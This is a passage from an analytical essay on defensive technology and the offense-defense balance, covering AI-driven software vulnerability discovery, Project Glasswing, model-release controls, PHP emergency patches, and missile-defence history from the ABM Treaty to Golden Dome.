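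Sandberg thinks a technology's danger is easier to predict when it comes from the technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, because they have too many uses.

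AI is the most important example of a general-purpose technology, and people who share the same goal still disagree about whether to promote or delay it. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could help with many other risks, though he acknowledged that it was dangerous itself. Barnett and Scher would rather halt the development of leading AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe.

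The first premise is therefore fairly secure for narrow products such as air filters, which few people would mistake for weapons. It is much less secure for the tools people use to invent such products, and those tools may matter more in the long run.

### Steering development

Governments have made some technologies arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each saved a decade or more, but both were enormously expensive and driven by a contest with a rival. Sandberg considers solar power a more peaceful precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the price by nearly 90%. Anyone who pays for early production therefore makes the technology cheaper for all later buyers, including those in rival countries.

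Post-quantum encryption comes even closer to what Bostrom had in mind. A powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption people rely on. Before anyone had built one, researchers began to develop methods that would withstand it.

Shared protection is also easier to supply because one willing funder may be enough. Suppose 20 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of paying for a new vaccine. The chance that at least one does is 64%. In Hirshleifer's terms, the invention is a best-shot good. But the same arithmetic applies to 20 laboratories that each have a 5% chance of creating a dangerous germ. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse, because a single laboratory that misjudges the danger can impose it on everyone. Many independent funders speed up both protective and dangerous inventions, so somebody still has to favour the protective ones.

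Governments have often been unwilling to pay for shared protection. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a historical "deep reluctance" to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise. Businesses find it hard to make money from a design that anyone can copy. According to Buterin, the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, which encourages people to think about which team will win the industry.

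Buterin has proposed several ways of paying for public goods without leaving the choice to a central planner. In the latest, called deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to some result. AI models extend these judgements to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. He asks for small comparisons because people answer large questions badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Schemes like deep funding suit volunteers who maintain small but widely used software, while vaccine factories probably still need a government's budget.

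### Whether there is enough time

Even successful steering takes years, and solar power needed decades of support before it could compete with coal. Critics in the AI safety community told Buterin that d/acc would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence another three. On that timeline, the world would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay, which had said little about how to slow it down.

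Buterin's first answer is to make users, and perhaps also the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, legally liable for the harm it does. A less familiar suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give laboratories and data centres everywhere a reason to secure their machines. But liability wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

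If liability were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. To keep running, each industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so no government could switch off everyone else's chips and keep its own running.

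Using chips that foreigners could help switch off is a form of mutual restraint, and it would treat rivals much more equally than export controls, which Buterin describes as trusting our side and not the other. But governments would have to agree to buy such chips, and also deal with the many chips without this feature.

Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. They would give defensive technology time to mature. His answer concedes a good deal to the critics. Defensive technology was attractive partly because it didn't require rivals to agree on anything, but if AI is developing quickly, d/acc may need rivals to agree just so that it has time to work. When Buterin wrote this in January 2025, he was planning for the possibility that the dangerous period was five years away, and nearly two of those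 years have now passed.

### What happens when both sides invest more

A defence that works today may stop working when attackers spend more, even if defenders match them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the balance changes as both sides invest more, and one of their models concerns software.

Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number that the attacker can use is

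S = A × (100 − D) / 100

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a system with 100 flaws, extra effort on both sides at first helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half, extra effort helps the defender, because the defender misses fewer of them. A defender who finds all 100 is safe no matter how hard the attacker searches.

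A ground invasion follows the same pattern. Imagine a front with ten sectors, each with room for one division, where the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If each side has two divisions, the defender has to spread them over all ten sectors, while the attacker can concentrate on two and get 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, no attackers get through.

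The balance shifts to defence in this way only if a fully defended point is safe and the defender can eventually cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would interfere with each other. With one interceptor per missile and an 80% chance of stopping each missile, on average 2 out of 10 missiles reach the target, or 20 out of 100.

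They leave biological attacks for later research, but clean indoor air meets their second condition better than vaccines do, because it protects against a route of infection that many diseases share.

AI will probably increase both sides' efforts very quickly. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of experts might cost about a million dollars for each promising new approach to a hard cryptography problem. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worse, but only one has to work when checking them is cheap.

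This could make software safer in the end and more dangerous on the way there. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. On the other hand, AI tools may be more alike than human experts are. If both sides' tools found the same flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with nothing to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. (Bressler and colleagues' model of arming states gives a similar warning, since a partial shift towards defence can leave both worse off.)

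### The need for a defence in every domain

An attacker can choose where to attack. If the defences in each of Buterin's four domains independently had a 90% chance of holding against some future threat, all four would hold only 66% of the time. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because it would have to work against every weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and they expect some, especially biological weapons, to remain much easier to make than to defend against.

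Deterrence can't easily fill the gaps, because if AI puts powerful weapons within reach of small groups, some of them, such as suicide terrorists, will not care about retaliation. Barnett and Scher think it might help to strictly control the supplies needed for dangerous technologies and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Surveillance might help too, and they suggest that AI monitors could do it with less loss of privacy if their memories were wiped afterwards. But most of these measures would give central authorities more power, which Buterin wants to avoid.

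The objection is a convincing argument against relying on defensive technology alone, but a weaker one for neglecting it. Barnett and Scher accept that such technology could prevent some disasters. For example, a filter that stops most airborne diseases saves lives even if it does nothing to prevent cyberattacks.

### Fixing software that rivals share

Sandberg warns that differential technology development will fail where people are in a zero-sum contest, or believe they are. Software security is a good test of this claim because states constantly attack one another's computers but often run the same programs.

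A published software fix is a nonrival good, and it is very hard to exclude anyone from it. A power company in Ohio and one in Iran can install the same update. A fix written in one country can even protect a rival from that country's government. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four flaws in Microsoft Windows that its developers did not know about. If Microsoft had found and fixed them first, Iran would have benefited along with every other Windows user. Many governments are thought to keep collections of such flaws, which gives them a reason to want some flaws to stay unfixed.

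The fix also tells attackers that there was a flaw and roughly where to look. People who install it are safer, but those who don't may be in more danger than before. Suppose that half of the remaining machines install a fix every *h* days and that attackers need *t* days to take advantage of it. The share of machines still exposed when the attacks begin is

2^(−t/h)

If half of the remaining machines are updated every two days (*h*) and attackers need four days (*t*), a quarter of the machines are exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the share rises to 71%. To bring it back to a quarter, *h* would have to fall to 12 hours.

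The case for finding and fixing software flaws is stronger now that many people can run similar AI models on the same code, because a flaw that one of them finds is less likely to stay hidden from the rest. The security researcher Eric Rescorla once argued that finding flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. If so, a fix may draw attention to a flaw that would have stayed hidden. That worry was reasonable when searching depended on a few experts with different habits.

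### Project Glasswing

One way round this problem is to let defenders search for software flaws first. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. According to Fortune (2026), the company worried that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

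The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave details of some flaws that developers had fixed. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

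Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why a head start is valuable. If defenders use the model to find 50 of 100 flaws while attackers find 10 without it, the attackers can use only five. If both sides have the model and find 50 each, the attackers can use 25.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found overstates the protection. But a fix to a browser or operating system used worldwide also protects users in China and Russia.

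The fixes were shared protection, but access to the model was a club good. All 11 original partners are based in the United States, and software used mainly in countries without a partner was less likely to get the same attention. Anthropic also wanted to preserve a lead in AI, which is a positional good. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argued that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

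Excluded states could install the fixes, but they could not know what else the model had found. Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A cautious Chinese government might reasonably have concluded that it needed its own model. But Chinese companies were already building competing models, so it is hard to tell whether Glasswing changed anyone's plans.

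Defenders' head start was unlikely to last. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, while securing the world's software might take years.

In October Anthropic began letting other security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body might reassure other countries more than an American company can, depending on who ran it and whether those countries could join.

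### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government soon showed that it could also take such tools away. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), however, describes the result as licensing in practice.

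Withdrawing an AI model keeps it from both attackers and defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, taking a tool away from both sides makes software safer if each side would have found fewer than half of the flaws with it, and more dangerous if each would find more than half even without it. Nobody knows which case applied in June. If the aim was to give American agencies time to prepare, they may have benefited in a way that foreign defenders did not.

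Even friendly governments could lose access to an American model within days, which gave them a reason to develop their own. Doing so would make them less dependent on the United States but add competitors to the race. The US government could have reassured them by explaining what it was testing for, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

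### The PHP fixes

Emergency fixes to PHP in October showed that a public fix can spread protection widely but unevenly. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in it, and its developers released the fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

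Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). That is encouraging, though some break-ins take months to discover.

The fixes were open to everyone, so no state was excluded and none had a reason to respond by building a rival version. This is about as close as cyber defence comes to meeting the fourth premise. But the fixes didn't protect people who failed to install them in time. The BBC has staff who can restrict a website at short notice, while a small clinic may not know that its website uses PHP.

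Money and technical help could reach many of these people. Governments could pay for automatic updates and for staff to look after neglected systems, including those in poorer countries. They would have a selfish reason to do so, since criminals and spies can use a hijacked server in one country to attack computers in another. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar reason to send vaccine and technicians abroad during the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

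## Defences that make other states less secure

The case for defensive technology assumes that protection doesn't free its holder to attack. The PHP fixes meet this condition, since updating a website's software doesn't help its owner break into other websites. A missile shield may not meet it, because a government that no longer fears retaliation has one less reason to keep the peace. The same worry can apply to forts, city shelters and, in rare cases, food stores.

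### Vests, forts and hostages

Jervis notes that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests. A vest can't hurt anyone, but a robber who wears one has less to fear from an armed guard, so he may attempt a robbery that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Germany's western fortifications had a similar effect in the 1930s. They made it much harder for France to keep its promise to protect Czechoslovakia and Poland, even though the forts could not be used to attack either country. In September 1939 Germany could leave a weaker force behind the forts while most of its army invaded Poland.

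Mutual nuclear deterrence works only while both populations are exposed to retaliation. Jervis concludes that this reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive": "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." Missiles aimed at cities count as defensive because their owner could credibly threaten to fire them only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies, while a shield over one's own cities counts as offensive because it would let its owner attack without suffering retaliation.

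The effect of a missile defence on other states' security therefore depends more on what it protects than on how it works. Hardened missile silos and warning radars help a state retaliate without making a first strike easier. For this reason, some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields.

### A shield against a hundred warheads

An example with invented numbers shows why a rival might fear even a leaky shield. State B has 100 nuclear warheads. If state A struck first, 20 of them would survive, and the prospect of 20 warheads landing on its cities is enough to deter A. Then A builds a defence that stops 75% of incoming warheads. If *N* is the number B has, *s* the share that survives a first strike and *q* the share that A's defence stops, the number that reach A in retaliation is

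N × s × (1 − q)

The shield reduces this to 100 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 5. To get back to 20, B needs a total of 400 warheads.

| | B's warheads | Reach A if B strikes first | Reach A in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| A's shield stops 75% | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| B builds up in response | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| B builds up for a 90% shield, but the real one stops 75% | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |

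In the second row, an all-out attack by B would still land 25 warheads, more than enough to deter A. The shield therefore can't protect A from the attack it is supposedly meant to stop. It is much more useful against the few missiles B would have left after an attack by A, so B has good reason to see it as part of a plan for a first strike, whatever A intends.

In the third row, A is as exposed as it was before it built the shield. In the last row, A is worse off because B has prepared for a better shield than A built. Military planners often overestimate an opponent's defences in this way because they would rather have too many warheads than too few.

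B needs 400 warheads only if A can still destroy four-fifths of them. If A can destroy at most 80, B needs only 160. B could also keep its 100 warheads and put more of them on submarines or mobile launchers. If 80 survived a first strike instead of 20, then 20 would get through the shield. This would restore deterrence without adding any warheads, and A should hope B chooses it.

In this arithmetic, 20 warheads would deter A but 5 might not. That is doubtful, because five warheads could kill millions of people, and few governments would start a war if they expected that many deaths. But B can't be sure that 5 would deter A, and in a crisis it would know that it could land 25 warheads by firing first and only 5 by waiting. A false alarm would therefore be more dangerous for both countries.

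### The ABM Treaty and the shelters

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to verify compliance. Two years later they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site after a few months of operation.

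The treaty deliberately left both populations exposed, which its critics found intolerable. Jervis counts it, along with the Washington naval agreements, among the rare treaties that restricted weapons useful for attack.

It did not cover shelters, although these can also protect a city's people. In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence. He had described shelters as insurance in case an enemy miscalculated. The Soviet programme was larger. In 1978 the CIA estimated that it had more than 100,000 full-time staff and blast shelters for the country's leaders and for 10–20% of city dwellers. The agency doubted that the programme would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war.

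Jervis was more worried in an article published the same year. He saw some evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to defend itself again instead of relying on deterrence, and he thought such an effort would create a severe security dilemma even if Soviet motives were peaceful. He put "passive" protection of cities in the same category as active protection. If shelters halved the deaths from each warhead, B's 20 surviving warheads would kill only as many people as 10 would have without them, and B would need 200 warheads instead of 100 to make up the difference.

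Using shelters would also alarm the other side. Moving millions of people into them or out of the cities would take days, and the other side would see it happening. An evacuation during a crisis might look like the last step before a first strike, which would give the other side a reason to fire before the cities were empty. A government that sent people to nearby shelters only after detecting an attack would save fewer people, but it would not look as if it were about to start a war.

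### Reagan's offer

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that could make nuclear missiles obsolete. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Reagan considered it much safer than relying on the threat of mutual destruction, according to the Nuclear Museum, and offered to share it with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe the offer and feared that SDI would give the United States a first-strike advantage.

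Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks ended without a deal. Under the final American proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, and both could continue the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory during that time. According to *Making the History of 1989*, the Soviets thought tests in space might lead to offensive weapons there, while Reagan believed Congress would not pay for a programme restricted to the laboratory.

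In *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, Reagan called SDI a "guarantee against cheating", which would spare each side from watching the other for hidden missiles, and a protection against some future "madman". Both purposes make most sense in a world that has already given up its missiles. If the other side has secretly kept ten, a defence that stops 75% of them is very valuable, and nobody needs to overwhelm it to deter an attack. But both countries still had thousands of missiles, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own while trusting the United States to hand over the defence.

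The Soviets had several reasons not to trust Reagan's promise to share the shield. At Reykjavik Gorbachev pointed out that the Americans would not share even oil equipment or dairy machinery, so they were unlikely to share their most advanced weapons technology. Knowing exactly how the shield worked would also help anyone trying to get past it, so the Americans would always have a reason to hold something back. And Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share, and a later president could easily have cancelled the offer.

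Even an honest exchange might not have made both countries safe. Suppose that A and B each have 100 warheads, that 20 would survive a first strike, and that both have the same 75% shield. Whoever strikes first lands 25 warheads and receives 5 in return. Without the shields, the attacker would have landed 100 and received 20. Sharing has made war less destructive, but it has also reduced the damage a country would suffer in return for starting one.

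Whether the shields make the two countries safer overall depends on how much more likely they make war. They reduce the total number of warheads that land from 120 to 30, so the two countries would suffer fewer explosions on average unless war became more than four times as likely. Reagan's supporters could reasonably think such a large increase was improbable. If both shields stopped 99% of warheads, an all-out attack would land only one, and neither side would have much to fear. But the two sides would have to pass through the more dangerous middle range to get there.

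### After the treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", American officials' term for hostile countries such as North Korea. The United States then built a small defence with 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia had well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

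Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that the withdrawal still gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop weapons that could get past American defences. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new delivery systems and described them as a direct response to the withdrawal. He had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, and Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway. But his explanation isn't absurd, because, as Lamb and Grego point out, governments respond to what a defence may be able to do in future as well as to what it can do now. America's forty-four interceptors didn't threaten Russia's deterrent, but the treaty no longer limited how many more it could build.

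### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a layered defence, based on land, at sea and in space, to protect the United States from missiles, aircraft and drones. The project later became known as Golden Dome. Earlier policy was to stop only rogue states' missiles, but Trump's order also covers attacks by "peer" adversaries, which means Russia and China. The order also calls for ways to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch.

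The space layer is the least proven part. Its interceptors would try to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are still burning. Each interceptor in low orbit is over the right place only briefly, so most are out of reach at any moment. If one in a hundred were close enough, having ten available would require 1,000 in orbit. Scoles, in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, describes companies still competing to build the constellation.

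Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition for these interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The next requires each to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Every team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. Flight tests begin in 2027.

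Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general in charge of Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on US leaders. The second stage, due in 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what this will cost. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years, an average of $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that carrying out the whole executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, an average of $60 billion a year. Part of the gap may reflect different designs, since Guetlein says that outside estimators don't understand the Pentagon's plan. But the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

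Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme has committed all its funding, but that future funding is uncertain. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-off funding and only $398 million in its regular budget. Senate appropriators objected, proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and demanded an independent estimate of the total cost. In August Guetlein had warned that the project was in danger without a funding agreement.

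Supporters of Golden Dome argue that a government has a duty to protect its citizens, and that deterrence can only punish an attack after it happens. Deterrence may fail against a dictator who expects to die anyway, and it does nothing about a missile launched by mistake. Russia has defended Moscow with interceptors for decades, and both Russia and China kept building new missiles while the United States limited its own defences to threats from rogue states. Trump's order also promises that American forces could retaliate after an attack. Guetlein says the first priority is "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", a much narrower aim than stopping everything Russia could fire.

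Some of this would protect other countries too. If four interceptors each had an even chance of hitting a missile that Russia had launched by accident, the missile would have only a 6% chance of getting through. Saving an American city would also make it much less likely that the United States retaliated against a Russian one. Protecting the chain of command against a surprise attack can help in the same way as protecting missile silos, because leaders who expect to survive can wait to find out what is happening before they respond. (A bunker that lets leaders order retaliation also lets them hope to survive the enemy's, so it isn't entirely reassuring.)

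The second stage is much harder to justify on these grounds. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, but expect adversaries to respond anyway to Golden Dome's ambitious goals and enormous budget. They also argue that interceptors in space would make a crisis faster and more automated, which follows from the few minutes available to use them. If they are right, the United States could end up in the situation shown in the last row of the warhead table, where the shield works less well than the rival prepared for.

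Trying to stop a peer's whole arsenal is a bad trade-off even if the critics are only partly right. A defence limited to a few missiles would provide most of the protection against accidents and rogue states. Extending it to the whole arsenal adds most of the cost and causes nearly all of the alarm in other states.

### How Russia and China have responded

Russia and China issued a joint statement in May 2025 that called the project deeply destabilising. In October 2026 Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, said the project would soon lead the United States to place strike weapons in space, as RIA Novosti reported in *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). The complaint is partly propaganda, but an interceptor that can hit a missile in flight could probably also hit a satellite.

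Russia can respond quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Lamb and Grego note that Russia could put more warheads on the missiles it already has. China is expanding its arsenal from a much lower base. Golden Dome can't have caused that expansion, which began years earlier, but it may well make China less willing to stop.

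A limited missile defence matters far more to a country with a small arsenal. If American interceptors could stop 50 warheads and 300 Russian warheads survived a first strike, 250 would still get through. If 60 Chinese warheads survived, the same interceptors would let only 10 through. The defence might therefore look modest to Russia but nearly complete to China.

Missile defences also make arms control harder. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. An American shield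 strengthens that argument, since any limit on China's warheads would make the shield more effective.

### Striking before others are protected

A missile defence can also be dangerous because the state that has it expects its rivals to have one soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century's worth of new technology within a decade. They give missile defence as one way this might lead to war. If the leading power had a truly effective defence and expected others to get one too, it might feel pressure to attack before it lost the advantage.

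If A's shield will be ready in ten years and B's in thirteen, then for three years A could attack B without suffering much damage itself, but not afterwards. A government that wanted only to survive might prefer to fight during those years if it was convinced that war was coming sooner or later. B can foresee this, so its own wish to survive gives it a reason to bomb A's shield, or start the war itself, while its missiles can still get through.

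The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but their government didn't start one. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had very few bombs in the first years and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. Still, it suggests that a leading power can choose not to attack while it has the advantage, even when it expects a hostile rival to catch up.

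The argument also depends on the defence being "truly effective". No defence is close to that today, and it isn't clear that rapid technological progress would favour interceptors over missiles. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a vastly larger economy could produce vastly larger nuclear arsenals. They also note that defending against a swarm of drones currently costs much more than building one, so a country that could stop every missile might still be vulnerable to drones. But the danger they describe would be real if one state suddenly got a working shield years before anyone else.

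### Food stores and clean air

A defence frees a state to attack only if the danger it removes had helped deter that state. Many measures that could protect people from extinction don't have this effect, or have it only in unusual circumstances.

Large food reserves could make other states less secure. A severe nuclear winter could starve the country that started the war, so a state with several years of food would have one less reason to avoid starting one. But fear of retaliation would still deter it, since the enemy's warheads would arrive before the famine. The reserve could change the state's decision only if the state also had a very good shield against nuclear attack, or if its enemy had no nuclear weapons.

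Food matters more in an ordinary war. The American government estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks, and some American commentators have wondered whether it is preparing for a conflict. A large reserve would help China withstand a blockade, which might make it bolder over Taiwan. It would also help China through a drought or a volcanic winter, and nobody can tell from the reserve's size which of these China is preparing for.

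Large food reserves are slow to build and hard to hide. A year of grain for 340 million people, at 200 kilograms each, weighs 68 million tonnes. A state that tried to stockpile several times that amount before launching a surprise attack would push up world prices and alert other states.

Protection against disease threatens other states even less. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend installing far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet that kills germs in the air, stockpiling advanced protective equipment, and tracking new pathogens. None of these can stop a warhead, so they don't affect nuclear deterrence. They could make other states less secure if the protected state planned to spread a disease itself. The usual remedy is to make the same protection available to the intended victims.

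### What makes a defence less threatening

These cases suggest five features that make a defence less alarming. A fixed defence can't accompany an invading army, and a partial one leaves a rival able to retaliate. Gradual construction gives the rival time to adjust, and openness to inspection means the rival doesn't have to assume the worst. If the defence is available to both sides, neither gains an advantage from it.

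Germany's western forts show the risk of relying on any such list. They could not move, they took years to build, Nazi propaganda boasted about them, and France had a stronger line of its own. They still helped Germany attack Poland. The five features can reduce fear between states that are content to be left alone, but a state that wants its neighbour's land will use whatever security it has to help it attack.

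Immobile defences reassure other states most when those states fear invasion. Between the world wars, a committee of military experts judged that weapons that could not move under their own power, or could be moved only after long delay, could only be used to defend a state's own territory. At the Washington conference of 1922, the United States refused to discuss limits on its defences in Hawaii because they posed no threat to Japan. Strong American forts in the Philippines, however, could have protected a base for cutting off Japanese shipping, so their location would have made them a threat to Japan even though they could not move. In 1932, Germany complained that France's border forts were also offensive, presumably because they could shelter an army preparing to attack.

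Immobile defences are much less reassuring when states fear missiles instead of invasion. A city's shelters can't move, but if they were good enough they would weaken the other side's deterrent. Interceptors in orbit could also weaken it, and they aren't immobile, since they pass over every country several times a day.

A partial shield that stops a fixed percentage of missiles is unsafe because it is most useful after a first strike, as the warhead example shows. A partial shield that can stop only a few missiles, however many the enemy fires, is safe because it leaves a large arsenal almost untouched. The ABM Treaty imposed this kind of limit by capping the number of interceptors and sites. The number has to be small compared with the weakest rival's surviving force, which today would mean China's or North Korea's, not Russia's. American governments are unlikely to accept a limit low enough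 to reassure North Korea, since stopping its missiles is one of the main reasons for having a shield.

Unlimited growth in a country's defences can also raise suspicion because it goes beyond what the country seems to need. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was rearming for defensive purposes. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

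How gradually a state must build a defence depends on how fast its rival can respond. In the example, B needs 300 more warheads. If it can build 30 a year and A's shield improves slowly over ten years, B can keep up without losing its deterrent. If A finishes the shield in two years, B is exposed for the next eight. But building slowly also gives both sides more time to race and to consider a preventive attack. Golden Dome's planned completion date of 2035 gives Russia plenty of time to respond, and China somewhat less. A technological leap of the sort MacAskill and Moorhouse describe might give them almost none.

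Openness reassures other states only when what it reveals is reassuring. Jervis notes that weapons which depend on surprise are nearly always offensive, so a state that wants only to defend itself usually has less to hide. The ABM Treaty worked partly because satellites could see large radars and launch sites. Novelly (2026) reports in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that the Pentagon at first forbade officials even to discuss Golden Dome. If Lamb and Grego are right that the shield won't work, showing the Russians its test results might be the quickest way to calm them. But the United States would lose any deterrent effect an overrated shield might have, and the results would show an attacker where the gaps were. If the shield did work, letting the Russians inspect it would alarm them more.

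Sharing a defence works only if both sides receive it at the same time and believe beforehand that they will. Reagan's offer met neither condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced AI might eventually help make such offers believable, for instance through "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between two governments that can't trust each other. Such a system could release the design of a shield to both sides on the same day, or prevent either from using its forces during the transition. Nobody has built one, and rivals might find agreeing on the bot as hard as agreeing on the treaty.

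Under the ABM Treaty, both sides gave up most of their missile defences, which was easier than exchanging them. This may still be the better way to keep the two sides equal when shields would leave millions of people exposed even if they worked. Giving up air filters for the same reason would be absurd, because a government can publish a filter's design without revealing how to defeat it, and the people who install one are safer immediately, whether or not a neighbouring country has finished installing its own.
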